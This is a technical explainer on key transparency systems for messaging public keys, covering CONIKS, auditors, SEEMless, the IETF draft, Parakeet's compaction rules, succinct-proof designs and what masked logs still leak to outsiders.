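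To audit an operator, a phone or an outside party follows the operator's chain of signed roots. It checks the signature on each new root and confirms that the hash inside matches the previous root, which it has kept. The CONIKS paper calls the outside parties auditors. Like witnesses, they keep only the last root, but they do not countersign it. An auditor stores less than a kilobyte per operator, so one machine can follow thousands of operators. Messaging companies would audit one another, each sending its latest signed root to the others at the start of each epoch. Alice's phone would then ask a few of them, chosen at random, which root they saw from her operator, and compare it with its own.

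This only works if the phone has a reasonably accurate clock, safe storage for its last checks and a way to reach others that the operator cannot block. If it finds two contradictory roots, it should send them to every auditor it can reach. The CONIKS paper leaves the details of that procedure to future work. Mike Hearn told the mailing list about the draft by Melara and colleagues in December 2014, and said it was a bit unclear what a user should do after a failed check.

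### Default and strict users

People lose their private keys when they lose their phones, so Melara and colleagues offer two policies for changing a key. Each entry records which policy applies.

Under the default policy, the operator accepts a new key for Bob even if his old key has not signed it. This lets Bob recover his account with a password or some other check, but the operator could also change his key and claim that he asked for it. Under the strict policy, a new key is valid only if Bob's old key has signed the change. If Bob loses that key, he loses his username for good. The operator may mark the name as permanently closed, so that someone who later finds the old key cannot take over the name. Closing accounts gives the operator little extra power, because it can already make an account unusable by refusing to answer requests.

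Alice's phone has to help enforce the strict policy. In the mailing-list exchange *Verification of strict key change policy in CONIKS?*, Tao Effect (2016) asked how Alice would check a change to Bob's key. Melara answered that Alice's phone would see the strict flag, store Bob's current key and accept a new one only if the stored key had signed it. The 2015 paper had not specified this step, which Melara and an undergraduate worked out later. It protects people who already have Bob's key, but not someone looking him up for the first time, who has no stored key to compare.

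A separate setting controls who can read Bob's public key. By default, anyone who knows his username can look it up, and the operator limits the rate of lookups. Under the strict setting, Bob encrypts the public key in his entry and gives the decryption key to the contacts he chooses. Others can still check that his entry is consistent, but cannot read the public key.

### What it costs

Melara and colleagues estimated the overhead for a directory of 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) users, with one epoch an hour and 1% of users changing or adding keys each day, or about 2^21 (two million) changes per epoch. The sizes below are for elliptic-curve signatures.

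| Task | What the phone or auditor downloads | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Look up one person | signature, 33 hashes, proof of the index | 1,216 bytes |
| Monitor one's own entry for an epoch | signature, 21 hashes | 736 bytes |
| Monitor one's own entry for a day | the same, 24 times | about 17.6 kB |
| Follow one operator's roots for a day | 24 signed roots of 104 bytes each | 2.5 kB |

Monitoring takes fewer hashes than a lookup because the operator sends only those that have changed since the last epoch. A hash near the root changes almost every epoch, because some of the two million key changes fall below it, while a hash far down the tree covers only a few people and usually stays the same. When n people change their keys, about log2(n) hashes on a path change on average, which is about 21 for two million changes.

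One passage in the paper gives 19.1 kB for a day's monitoring, which does not match the paper's figure for an epoch. The lower figure also depends on the operator keeping the same nonce. If the operator changed the nonce every hour, the phone would need all 33 hashes each time, or about 27 kB a day.

These figures for phones are calculated, while those for the operator were measured on a Java prototype running on one server with a 2.4 GHz processor. The prototype took 2.6 seconds on average to add 1,000 entries to a directory of 10 million users. The CONIKS paper describes 1,000 as about three times the number of changes to expect in an hour, but if 1% of 10 million users make a change each day, that comes to about 4,200 an hour. At the same speed, the server would need only 11 seconds to add that many.

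A directory of 4.3 billion users would have about 1.8 million changes an hour. If processing time grew in proportion to the number of changes, one such server would need about 78 minutes to process them and would fall behind. Melara and colleagues expected an operator of that size to divide the tree among several machines, which is easy because indexes spread evenly across it, but they did not test this.

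Checking takes users little compute. On a laptop, verifying a path in the directory of 10 million users took 159 microseconds, and verifying a signature took about 400.

### Owners who do not notice

CONIKS detects a false key for Bob only if his phone raises an alarm and he acts on it. In March 2016, Melara reported on Freedom to Tinker the views of the engineers her team had consulted about this and other obstacles.

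She called warnings the biggest challenge. Bob's phone warns him when it finds an unexpected key. This happens during an attack, but also when he adds a new device or reinstalls the app to recover a lost account. A clock that disagrees with the server's can also cause a false alarm about inconsistent roots. People who see many false alarms start to ignore warnings, so an operator could carry out a real attack unnoticed.

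Account recovery makes this harder. In an early version of CONIKS, every user was in effect a strict user, because a key could change only if the old key signed the change. The engineers asked for something more forgiving, so the team added the default policy. But the engineers also saw that policy's weakness, and one of their main conditions for deployment was a recovery procedure that shows who started it.

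The companies also worried about their reputations. If an outsider finds two contradictory roots, the signatures prove that both came from the company's server, but not whether an intruder, a software fault or a dishonest employee was responsible. Users might leave for a competitor that has no log and therefore never has an inconsistency to explain. Melara and colleagues had earlier argued that a log might help a company resist a secret government order, since obeying the order would leave public evidence and harm the company, though they noted that legal experts disagree about whether this argument works.

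The plan for companies to audit each other also proved difficult. Email providers might audit each other if they agreed on common formats. Services such as iMessage and Signal do not exchange messages with other services, so they would have to find outside auditors that both they and their users trust. Melara thought smaller services, such as Tor Messenger, might find it easier to adopt CONIKS, but she had no date for any deployment.

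Google released a variation of CONIKS in 2017 that let users audit their own keys, according to *One Protocol to Rule Them All?* (2023). *Speranza* (2023), a paper on software signing, reports that Google's system closely followed CONIKS and has since been abandoned. Apple's system for iMessage is also based on CONIKS, as Len, Chase and colleagues (2024) report in *OPTIKS*.

### A false key that lasts an hour

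Bob's phone has to check every epoch, including those it missed while it was off, because the chain fixes the order of the signed roots but does not prove how one tree relates to the next.

Suppose the ten o'clock tree holds Bob's true key, the operator replaces it with a false one at eleven, and the operator puts the true key back at twelve. All three roots have valid signatures and each contains the hash of the one before, so an auditor following the chain finds nothing wrong. If Bob's phone checks only the twelve o'clock tree, it finds the right key and misses the attack, which only a check against the eleven o'clock root reveals. The operator could also delete an entry or reset its history without breaking the chain, because CONIKS overwrites a leaf when a key changes and gives no proof that old entries remain.

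Len and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which a CONIKS auditor does the same small amount of work per epoch however large the directory is, but owners have to check their keys every epoch. Perrin (2015) made the same point in the mailing-list thread *Another Take At Public Key Distribution*, noting that if an owner goes offline after one check and returns ten epochs later, their phone has to check all ten.

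This amount of data is manageable with hourly epochs. The operator would like to publish more often so that new keys take effect quickly, but that increases the total. The next table applies the CONIKS paper's formula, 64 + 32·log2(n) bytes per epoch, to the same directory of 4.3 billion users, with the logarithm rounded up.

| Time between roots | Download per epoch | Download per day | Catching up after 30 days offline |
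|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 896 bytes | 0.9 kB | 27 kB |
| 1 hour | 736 bytes | 17.7 kB | 530 kB |
| 1 minute | 544 bytes | 783 kB | 23.5 MB |
| 10 seconds | 480 bytes | 4.1 MB | 124 MB |

Four megabytes a day is a lot for a background check that almost never finds anything, and the phone also has to verify thousands of signatures each day. If the operator deletes old trees to save space, it cannot prove to a phone that has been off what those trees contained. With slow epochs, however, the service needs temporary bindings. Perrin objected that these rely on phones to schedule a later check by their own clocks, which are often wrong, so phones would raise false alarms and miss real problems.

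### The argument over outside verifiers

In July 2015, Erbsen (2015), who was working with Yahoo's encrypted email team, opened the thread with a rival design in which independent verifiers check every change to the directory before anyone relies on it. Each entry would name the key that must sign its replacement and carry a version number that never goes down. The verifiers would see masked indexes and signatures, but no usernames. Alice's phone would accept Bob's key only if enough verifiers, such as any three out of five, had signed the new root. As long as every group large enough to approve a root includes an honest verifier, the operator cannot get a change accepted that Bob's entry does not allow.

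Bob could also let the operator recover his account by giving it a signing key of its own. If the operator then changed his entry, its signature would show that the operator, not Bob, had made the change. Erbsen pointed out that CONIKS leaves it unclear who made such a change. He reused CONIKS's private index, including the elliptic-curve formula that omits Γ from the challenge.

Perrin thought the main benefit was speed. With verifiers watching each change, an owner returning after ten epochs needs to check only the latest tree and a hash of the entry's history. Epochs can then practically last just a few seconds, which makes temporary bindings unnecessary. Even a million key changes a day would be about ten a second for each verifier. But he asked who would run the verifiers, and doubted that outsiders could reliably answer within seconds. In CONIKS, a slow or offline auditor does not stop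 anyone from sending a message.

He also thought that the verifiers would learn more about the directory than anyone does in CONIKS. Erbsen replied that outsiders can estimate the number of users in CONIKS too, from ordinary lookup proofs, and that dummy users could hide the number in either design. Perrin thought CONIKS could hide more by giving every entry a new position in each epoch. Melara and colleagues had suggested this, though it requires rebuilding the whole tree. Bonneau (2015), one of the CONIKS authors, agreed that this could completely hide the directory's size and rate of change. But a verifier has to recognise an entry from one epoch to the next to check its history, so this method seems incompatible with verifiers. Bonneau said that the team had recognised this trade-off.

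The disagreement is therefore about who does the work and who takes the risk. With CONIKS, Bob needs no outside service to confirm that his entry is correct, but his phone must keep up with every root. Verifiers relieve the phone and allow faster updates, but Bob has to trust that at least one of them is honest and can see masked entries change. Bonneau's *Two possible approaches to key transparency* (2016) also compares CONIKS with VerSum, in which phones send the same query to several servers that keep a public log. If the servers disagree, a step-by-step search identifies which answer is correct, so one honest server is enough. VerSum uses less bandwidth and simpler software, but it exposes the log and reveals to outside servers whom Alice is looking up.

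Google and Yahoo, which were working with CONIKS, moved towards outside checks. *EthIKS* (Bonneau, 2016) explains that they dropped temporary bindings and published roots more often. They also added a counter to each leaf that goes up whenever the entry changes. If Bob's counter was 3 when his phone was switched off and is still 3 a month later, the phone can skip checking the epochs in between. This is safe only if someone confirms that the operator raises the counter every time, because otherwise the operator could swap Bob's key for an hour and leave the counter at 3.

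Bonneau proposed giving this job to the Ethereum blockchain. The operator would store the tree in an Ethereum program that raises the counter with every change and offers no other way to alter an entry. At the time, Ethereum published a block about every 13 seconds at best, so new keys could take effect quickly. The design would also put a permanent public record of every change on the blockchain, a record CONIKS would not normally publish.

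*Privacy Preserving Verifiable Key Directories*, by Chase, Deshpande and Ghosh, kept the outside auditors but dropped the blockchain. It called the existing security analysis of CONIKS ad hoc and replaced it with formal definitions. In its design, the work of checking Bob's history grows with the number of times he has changed his key, rather than the number of epochs that have passed.

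## How an auditor checks that nothing was removed without reading entries

A CONIKS operator can swap Bob's key for an hour because every key change overwrites his leaf. *SEEMless* (Chase, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019), whose design grew out of *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Key Directories*, instead files each new key as a new entry under the owner's name and a version number, and keeps the old entry in the tree. An auditor then only has to check that the operator adds entries and never changes or removes them, which it can do without knowing whose entries they are.

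### A new entry for every key

Suppose Bob is on his third key and registers a fourth. In the earlier paper, Chase and colleagues have the operator keep two prefix trees, called "all" and "old". At the next epoch it makes these additions:

- It adds the new key to "all" under the label Bob|4.
- It adds the previous key to "old" under the label Bob|3, which retires it.
- It adds a marker to "all" under the label Bob|mark|2, because 4 is 2^2. Every version number that is a power of two gets a marker.

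The operator masks all these labels with the VRF, so they land at positions that look unrelated.

When Alice looks up Bob, her phone requires proofs that Bob|4 is in "all", that Bob|4 is not in "old", and that the marker Bob|mark|2 is in "all". The check against "old" stops the operator from giving her a key that Bob has retired.

The marker stops the operator from inventing a version far ahead of Bob's. Without markers, the operator could file a false key as Bob|900 and show it to Alice, and to catch this, Bob's phone would have to check that every number above 4 was unused. With markers, Alice's phone accepts version 900 only together with the marker for 512, the largest power of two below 900. Bob's phone can therefore rule out versions 512 to 1,023 with a single proof that this marker is absent.

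Bob gets at most one new version per epoch, so his version number cannot exceed the number of epochs. A directory that has published hourly for ten years has had 87,600 epochs. Bob's phone checks that versions 5, 6 and 7 are absent, and that the markers for 8, 16 and each further power of two up to 65,536 are absent too, which takes 17 proofs.

The hour-long swap now leaves a trace. The operator has to file the false key it gives Alice for Bob at eleven o'clock as Bob|5, then file the true key as Bob|6 to restore it at twelve. Both entries stay in the tree, so Bob's phone finds two versions he never requested, whether it checks that afternoon or a year later.

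For that later check, the operator sends Bob's phone each of his keys with the epoch in which it was added, and proofs against the roots of those epochs. The operator keeps the old roots in a separate append-only tree. The number of lookups is roughly the number of keys Bob has had plus the logarithm of the number of epochs. With four keys and ten years of hourly epochs, that is about 20 lookups. In CONIKS, a phone that had been off for a year would need 8,760 checks to catch up.

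The owner's work hardly depends on the number of epochs, so the operator can publish more often. In experiments by Chase and colleagues, key changes took effect in less than a minute, compared with the hour proposed in earlier work.

Bob's phone still has to store a record of when he changed his keys, because the log cannot show who asked for a change. At least one honest auditor also has to check the additions in every epoch. Each check involves only two consecutive roots, so auditors can split the epochs between them.

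### Append-only zero-knowledge sets

Chase and colleagues define what the tree must guarantee separately from how the operator builds it. They start from the zero-knowledge set, which Micali, Rabin and Kilian introduced in 2003. It lets someone commit to a set of labels and values with one short string, then prove what value a label has, or that it has none, without revealing anything about the other labels. The append-only version adds two algorithms. One takes a batch of new labels and values and produces a new root and an update proof. The other takes the old and new roots and the proof, and accepts or rejects the update.

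The set is sound if no operator can practically do either of the following:

- produce valid proofs of two different answers for the same label under the same root;
- produce a valid update proof between two roots when a label that had a value under the old root has a different value, or none, under the new one.

The proofs are private if a program given only the query answers and some specified extra information, called the leakage, can produce proofs that nobody can distinguish from the operator's. The real proofs then reveal nothing beyond the answers and the leakage. For this set, the leakage is the number of entries at the start and the number added in each update.

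The update has to reveal something because, as Chase and colleagues point out, there would be no reasonable way to define its soundness if it hid even whether the operator was inserting or deleting. An operator could hide more by committing to the whole set afresh in every epoch. Outsiders would then learn only that an update took place. This takes far more work, and outsiders can no longer follow an entry from one epoch to the next. Bonneau had described the same trade-off in CONIKS.

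### One insertion and two roots

This example uses a small prefix tree from the IETF draft by McMillion and Linker. The tree has five entries, with masked labels of five bits instead of 256. The operator adds a sixth entry, F.

| Entry | Masked label |
|---|---|
| A | 00010 |
| B | 00101 |
| C | 10001 |
| D | 10111 |
| E | 11011 |
| F (new) | 01101 |

```
        before                           after

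         root                            root'
        /    \                          /     \
      N0      N1                     N0'       N1
     /  \    /  \                   /   \     /  \
   N00   Z  N10  LE               N00    LF  N10  LE
   / \      / \                   / \        / \
  LA  LB   LC  LD                LA  LB     LC  LD
```

Each leaf is the hash of a masked label and a commitment. An interior node is H(0x03 ‖ left child ‖ right child), and Z, a string of 32 zero bytes, stands in for a missing child.

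The path for 01101 goes left and then right, and ends at the empty place Z. The operator sends the auditor F's masked label and commitment, the depth at which the path ended, and the hashes N00 and N1. The auditor already holds the old root. It does the following:

1. It computes N0 = H(0x03 ‖ N00 ‖ Z).
2. It computes H(0x03 ‖ N0 ‖ N1) and checks that the result is the old root.
3. It computes the new leaf, LF = H(0x02 ‖ 01101 ‖ commitment).
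4. It computes N0′ = H(0x03 ‖ N00 ‖ LF).
5. It computes root′ = H(0x03 ‖ N0′ ‖ N1) and stores this as the new root.

The auditor can tell that all five old entries are still there without seeing any of them. Suppose the operator removed B while adding F. N00 would have a different value in the new tree. If the operator sent the old value, the auditor would compute the root of a tree that still contained B, which would not match the root of the operator's tree. If it sent the new value, the check in step 2 would fail. As with the consistency proof, the operator could pass only by finding two inputs with the same hash.

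Sometimes a new entry's path ends at an occupied leaf. For example, the path for a new label 10110 ends at D, at position 101. The operator then also sends D's masked label and commitment, and the auditor moves D down to the level where the two labels first differ, here the fifth bit.

In a tree of a billion entries, the proof for one insertion is as long as an inclusion proof, about 30 hashes. Insertions in the same batch share the hashes near the root, so a batch of 1,024 needs about 20,000 hashes, or 0.6 MB. The proof therefore grows with the number of changes but hardly grows with the size of the directory.

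### The auditor's procedure in the IETF draft

McMillion and Linker also give each version of a label its own entry, but they use a single prefix tree and no "old" tree. After each batch of changes, the operator adds the prefix tree's new root and the time to a second tree, the log tree. The log tree stores entries in order of arrival, like the eight-entry log, so its consistency proofs are short.

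A sequence of lookups called a binary ladder replaces the markers. Versions start at 0. To establish that Bob's latest version is 6, the operator proves that versions 0, 1 and 3 are present and that 7 is absent. It then searches between 3 and 7 and proves that 5 and 6 are present. The operator could not use the same log entry to prove a different latest version to anyone else.

Unlike SEEMless, the draft allows the operator to remove entries from the prefix tree, under a condition that depends on certain log entries the draft calls distinguished. These occur about once per monitoring window, a period the operator sets, and label owners have to check every one.

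For each new log entry, the operator sends the auditor the time and three lists of leaves: those it added, those it removed, and those that moved up the tree because a neighbour disappeared. Each leaf consists of a masked label and a commitment. The operator also sends one combined proof for all of them, computed from the previous prefix tree. The auditor then takes these steps:

1. It checks that the time is not earlier than that of the previous log entry. Phones use these times to decide which parts of the log they can skip, so users who disagreed about them could end up with different keys for Bob.
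2. It checks that each list is in order of masked label and contains no label twice. A label in the list of moved leaves must not be in either of the other lists. A label may be both added and removed, which replaces its commitment.
3. For each added label that is not also being removed, it checks that the previous tree had no entry there.
4. It checks that every removed or moved leaf was in the previous tree.
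5. It checks that every removed leaf had appeared in at least one distinguished log entry.
6. It recomputes the previous prefix tree's root from the proof and the removed and moved leaves, and compares this with the root it has stored.
7. It computes the new root of the prefix tree, adds this root and the time to the log tree as a new leaf, and computes the log tree's new root.
8. It may then sign the result and send the signature to the operator.

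The auditor needs the list of moved leaves because a hash does not show whether it came from a leaf or an interior node. If the operator removes B from the six-entry tree, the leaf A has no neighbour left and moves up to take the place of N00. If B's neighbour had been an interior node, it would have stayed where it was. From the hash alone, the auditor couldn't tell whether to move the node up, and if it chose wrongly it would compute a different root from the operator's.

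Step 5 prevents the hour-long swap in a different way from SEEMless. The operator can add a false key at eleven, but it can remove the key at twelve only if a distinguished log entry has included it by then, and Bob's phone has to check his label in that entry. After the removal, the prefix tree is identical to one that never held the false key. The log tree still contains the earlier roots, but an owner who was offline may no longer be able to learn what was under them. McMillion and Linker warn that owners who stay offline for longer than the maximum lifetime of log entries may miss a malicious change.

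The auditor needs some memory for step 5, because a leaf in this draft does not contain its insertion date. The auditor could keep a list of the leaves added since the latest distinguished log entry and reject the removal of any leaf on that list.

### What the auditor's signature covers

The auditor signs the log's configuration, the time of the latest log entry it has checked, the number of log entries and the root of the log tree. The configuration includes the log's public keys and the position at which the auditor started. The auditor is therefore confirming that the operator followed the rules for additions and removals from that position up to the signed root, but not before that position. If the operator changes auditors, a phone that has used the log before accepts the new one only if the previous auditor's signature covered changes up to the new auditor's starting point.

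The newest log entries may not have been audited yet. The operator sets a maximum delay, and Alice's phone rejects an auditor's signature that lags further behind the latest entry than that. Within that delay, her phone may rely on entries that only the operator has signed.

The auditor also does not check that the masked labels are correct, because it receives the VRF outputs without their proofs. An operator could add an entry at a random position that belongs to no label, and the auditor would accept it. This does not help the operator deceive Alice, because her phone checks the VRF proof for Bob's label. But the auditor cannot tell how many entries are real, or whether the version numbers behind the masked labels are consecutive.

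None of the eight steps checks the operator's timestamp against a clock. Phones do this themselves when they receive an answer. The draft relies on the auditor not to sign different versions of the log for different users, which the auditor's calculations cannot guarantee.

### Parakeet puts the date in the leaf

SEEMless lets an owner check old keys at any time, but the operator has to keep enough data to rebuild the tree as it was in any past epoch. Each insertion changes every node on the path to the root, and the operator stores the new state of each one. *Parakeet* (Malvai, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2023), a paper with several authors from Meta, estimates that SEEMless would need about 27 TB of storage within the first year for a service the size of WhatsApp. The estimate assumes about 5.4 million new keys a day and a similar number of replacements.

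Parakeet needs much less because each leaf contains the epoch of its insertion:

leaf = H(commitment, epoch)

Malvai and colleagues call the resulting structure an ordered zero-knowledge set. Suppose the operator inserts the labels 000 and 110 in epoch 1 and 011 in epoch 2. Anyone with the tree from epoch 2 can rebuild the tree from epoch 1 by leaving out the leaf marked epoch 2, so the operator keeps only the current tree. A proof against the latest root shows Bob both his key and when it was added, so his phone does not need the old roots.

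Parakeet also combines the "all" and "old" trees into one. When Bob moves from version 3 to version 4, the operator adds Bob|4 and Bob|3|stale to it in the same epoch.

Malvai and colleagues compared the two designs by writing their own version of SEEMless's data structure, giving it the same caching, and running both with a MySQL database on the same machine.

| | Parakeet | SEEMless's structure |
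|---|---|---|
| Users already in the directory | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| Time to add 100,000 users | 19 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Of which writing to the database | 12 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Accesses to persistent storage | one or two | 47 |

Parakeet was more than three times as fast even though its directory was larger. The directory took up about 4.5 GB for five million users, and Malvai and colleagues estimate from this that a billion users would need roughly 850 GB.

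At the speed in the table, Parakeet would add about 7.6 million users a day, fewer than the estimated ten million or so key changes a day at WhatsApp. The database took most of the time, so a large operator would need faster storage than this test used.

Checking takes much less computation. Parakeet calls its outside checkers witnesses, but they are auditors in the sense used here because they verify every batch of changes. One witness, running on a small rented server with a single physical core, verified a batch of 1,024 insertions in 69 milliseconds, or about 15,000 insertions a second.

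### Deleting old entries without hiding a false one

Even with one tree, storage grows forever, and deleting only the opening of a commitment leaves the masked label behind. Malvai and colleagues therefore add compaction, which deletes the whole leaf and lets the operator drop one interior node per deletion. They develop the rules for compaction by finding attacks on simpler versions.

The simplest rule lets the operator delete any entry older than a fixed age, and the auditor can check an entry's age from the epoch in its leaf. Under this rule, if Bob is on version 20, the operator could delete Bob|10|stale but keep Bob|10, so that his tenth key no longer appears retired. It could then give Alice that key as Bob's current one, and delete Bob|10 before Bob's phone next checks.

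Suppose instead that the operator may delete only in certain epochs, and that Bob's phone checks once between each deletion epoch and the next. If Bob is on version 10 and his phone checks right after one deletion, the operator can insert false versions 11, 12 and 13, use them, and remove them at the next deletion. To prevent this, the operator must be allowed to delete only entries older than the interval between deletions.

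This still fails if Bob has kept the same key for years, because his current entry is then old enough to delete. The operator could delete Bob|10 and Bob|9|stale, which makes version 9 look current again. It could then put both entries back before Bob's phone checks. Auditors could catch this by remembering every deleted label, but they would need as much storage as the operator.

The final design deletes entries in two steps. In a tombstone epoch, the operator marks old entries for deletion by replacing each one's value with a fixed marker. In a later epoch, it deletes the marked entries. The auditor checks that the operator marks only entries that are old enough, deletes only entries it marked earlier, and otherwise only adds to the tree.

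Bob's phone has to run its checks between the two steps. It confirms that the operator has not marked his current key. For each older version, it checks that the key and its "stale" entry are either both marked or both unmarked, or that the key is already gone. For the versions that remain, it checks that their dates increase and that the operator retired each key in the epoch when it added the next. It also checks, much as in SEEMless, that no later versions exist.

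Compaction therefore gives owners a deadline that SEEMless did not have. If Bob's phone is off from the marking to the deletion, the operator can remove his current key without his noticing in time. Malvai and colleagues consider this acceptable because a large service rarely needs to delete entries. They also argue that the deadline limits how long an operator can cheat a user undetected, as long as the user meets it.

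### Proofs short enough for a phone

At the volume Malvai and colleagues estimate for WhatsApp, the operator would add about 16 million entries a day, since each replaced key adds two. Checking them at the measured speed would take one core about 18 minutes a day, or somewhat longer in a larger tree. An auditor would also download about 11 GB a day, given the proof size worked out above for a billion entries. This is easy for a company but too much for a phone, so users have to trust that at least one auditor is honest.

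*Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* (Tomescu, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2019) explains why hash trees make it hard to keep both lookups and consistency proofs short. A consistency proof shows that no earlier entry was changed or removed. These proofs are short in a tree that stores entries in order of arrival, but lookups are not. In a tree sorted by label, lookups are short, but the consistency proof grows in proportion to the number of entries. A log can use both trees, as the IETF draft does, but then someone has to check that they contain the same data.

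The alternative replaces the hash with a polynomial. To commit to a set of numbers, the operator multiplies together (x − e) for every element e and evaluates the product at a number s that nobody knows. It does this in a group like the one used for the VRF, so the result stays hidden in an exponent. If one set contains another, the larger set's polynomial is a multiple of the smaller one's.

Suppose the old set is {1, 2}, the new set is {1, 2, 5} and s is 10. The old polynomial is (10 − 1)(10 − 2) = 72, and the new one is 72 · (10 − 5) = 360. To prove that it only added elements, the operator sends the quotient, 360 / 72 = 5, in hidden form. The auditor confirms that 72 · 5 = 360 using a bilinear map, an operation that can test one multiplication between hidden numbers. If the operator had removed 2, the old polynomial would no longer divide the new one, and the operator could not compute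 a valid quotient without knowing s.

The proof stays the same size however many elements the operator adds, but computing it takes time proportional to the size of the whole set. Tomescu and colleagues reduce this time by arranging many such commitments in trees, but both kinds of proof then take tens of kilobytes. In a dictionary of a million entries, the proof for looking up a label with 32 values is 94 KiB and takes 2.5 seconds to verify. A CONIKS lookup of a single key takes about 1.2 kB.

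The operator needs far more computation and memory than with a hash tree. Adding an entry takes a few seconds, and a dictionary of about a million entries needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Tomescu and colleagues say that the design is not yet practical. It also requires a setup ceremony to generate s and destroy it, because anyone who knew s could forge proofs. A large quantum computer could recover s from the public parameters, which would break the integrity of this design but not that of a hash-based log.

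VeRSA and Verdict, both published in 2022, are attempts at a better balance. VeRSA builds the directory on arithmetic modulo a large number whose prime factors must be unknown to everyone, and is designed to reduce the work of auditing enough that users can do it themselves. Verdict keeps a hash tree and adds a succinct proof that the old and new roots were computed correctly. Checking this proof takes much less work than recomputing the roots.

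The operator has to do much more work to produce such a proof. For a batch of 1,024 insertions into a billion-entry tree, recomputing both roots takes about 40,000 hashes, which a computer does in milliseconds. To prove the result, the operator must express every step of every hash as equations. SHA-256 typically needs more than 20,000 equations per 64-byte block, and each hash in the tree takes two blocks, so the batch needs more than 1.5 billion. Hash functions designed for these proofs can need only a few hundred equations each, but they are newer and less studied than SHA-256.

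*Whom do you trust?* (Pusch, Ford and colleagues, 2025) describes PRISM, a system in which every user's software automatically checks the integrity of the whole directory. PRISM uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces succinct proofs for ordinary programs, so its designers do not have to write the equations by hand. They claim that it performs substantially better than custom-built proof circuits, a result they call counterintuitive. The paper is a preprint, and its abstract gives no figures for this claim.

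The table compares proof sizes and times. The proof size in the first row is the estimate above, and the times are Parakeet's measurements, probably from a smaller tree.

| Design | Proof that the log only grew | Operator's cost | Checker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash tree, auditor recomputes the roots (Parakeet) | about 0.6 MB per 1,024 insertions | 47 ms to create and sign the proof | 69 ms per 1,024 insertions |
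| Append-only authenticated dictionary (Tomescu and colleagues) | tens of KiB | a few seconds per insertion, hundreds of GiB of memory for a million entries | seconds |
| Arithmetic modulo a large number (VeRSA) | short | large-number arithmetic for each update | low enough for users to audit |
| Hash tree with a succinct proof (Verdict) | short, even for large batches | proving every hash in the batch | one short proof |
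| Zero-knowledge virtual machine (PRISM) | succinct proof of a program's run | proving the whole program | automatic check by each user's software |

A succinct proof can also hide the data that the program used, so an outsider could check an update without receiving even the masked labels. This would protect the labels if the VRF key later leaked, unless the operator published the masked entries anyway. PRISM relies on an outside network to keep its data available, so its privacy depends on what the operator posts there.

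Pusch and colleagues want to prove both that the tree changed correctly and that each change is legitimate. A proof of legitimacy could enforce a rule like the strict policy in CONIKS, under which Bob's old key has to sign the new one. It is harder to see what the proof could establish when Bob loses his phone and recovers his account by text message, because the operator sends the message and reports the result.

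## What outsiders can still infer from a log they cannot read

An auditor that sees only masked labels and commitments can still count them and see when they arrive. A person who looks up one entry receives hashes that depend on other people's entries. Both are forms of leakage. A directory that outsiders can check always leaks something, so designers state exactly what it leaks and try to prove that it leaks nothing else.

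### Proving that nothing else gets out

Chase and colleagues define privacy for a whole directory much as they do for the append-only set, relative to a leakage function, L. This function takes the batch of changes in one epoch and returns whatever the designers accept that outsiders will learn, such as the number of changes. The definition compares two experiments in which a curious client chooses the changes that go into the directory, receives the published roots and update proofs, and looks up any labels it chooses.

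- In the real experiment, an honest operator holds the directory and follows the protocol.
- In the simulated experiment, a program called the simulator has to produce the same messages without the directory. For each epoch it receives only the output of L. For each lookup it receives only the label, the value and the version number, which the client may learn anyway.

The directory is L-private if some simulator, given only the output of the leakage function L, can produce proofs that no efficient client can distinguish from the real ones. The real proofs therefore reveal nothing to such a client beyond that output.

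When the simulator for an append-only set is told that an epoch adds four entries, it draws four random strings as masked labels and attaches four commitments that do not yet contain anything. If the client later looks up Bob, the simulator assigns him one of the four strings and makes up a matching VRF proof and commitment opening. An operator could not do this, because VRF outputs are unique and commitments are binding. The security proof makes it possible by treating the hash function as a source of random answers and letting the simulator choose them, which nobody can do with a real hash function such as SHA-256.

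The definition of L-privacy covers the contents of roots, proofs and answers, but not the time an answer takes, its size or the network address the query came from. An L-private directory can therefore still reveal a lot through its traffic.

### Telling when Bob changed his key

For CONIKS, Chase and colleagues derive this leakage function:

L(changes) = (number of new labels, masked labels of all existing entries that changed)

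The masked labels appear in it because CONIKS keeps each entry at one position and overwrites it. Chase and colleagues show that this allows what they call a tracing attack. The attack works in the four-user tree used earlier, where Bob's leaf is at position 110 and Dave's is next to it at 111.

1. In January, Dave looks up Bob and learns that Bob's index is 11001011.
2. Bob blocks Dave, and the operator refuses Dave's further lookups of Bob.
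3. Dave's phone keeps monitoring Dave's own entry. Every proof it receives has to include LB, the hash of Bob's leaf, because the phone cannot compute N11 without it.
4. On 3 March, LB changes between two o'clock and three o'clock. Dave now knows that Bob's entry changed in that hour.

The operator cannot withhold LB without breaking Dave's check of his own key.

A new nonce for every epoch would change every hash in the tree, but it would not hide Bob's change from Dave. Dave still has Bob's commitment from January, and each proof gives him the new nonce. He can hash Bob's old leaf with the new nonce and compare the result with the LB he receives. If they match, Bob's entry has not changed.

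The operator could prevent this by making a fresh commitment for every entry in every epoch, but it would have to recompute the whole tree each time. *Cryptographic Verifiability for Voter Registration Systems* (2025) applies a similar idea to voter rolls by re-encrypting all fields in each update, so the published ciphertexts do not show update patterns.

Moving all entries to new positions, as Melara and colleagues suggested, would also limit the attack. If the operator did this every midnight, Dave could follow Bob only until the first midnight after looking him up.

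Dave happened to be Bob's neighbour. Otherwise he would have to look up names until he found one whose path ran next to Bob's leaf. Unregistered names work too, since a proof of absence also contains the neighbours' hashes. In a directory of a billion people, this would typically take about 2.5 billion lookups, or eight years at ten lookups a second. In a directory of 3,000 people, it would take about 7,600 lookups, or 13 minutes.

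Chase and colleagues give several reasons why the date of a key change can be sensitive. The date may show when the owner discovered that someone had compromised the old key. A key that rarely changes is a more attractive target, because stealing it unlocks more messages. A thief who sees that the owner has not changed a stolen key knows that the theft has gone unnoticed.

### Counting changes without locating them

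SEEMless files every new key at a new position. Chase and colleagues give its leakage as two numbers:

L(changes) = (n_upd, n_new + n_mark)

Here n_upd is the number of existing labels that received a new key, n_new is the number of new labels, and n_mark is the number of existing labels whose version number reached a power of two.

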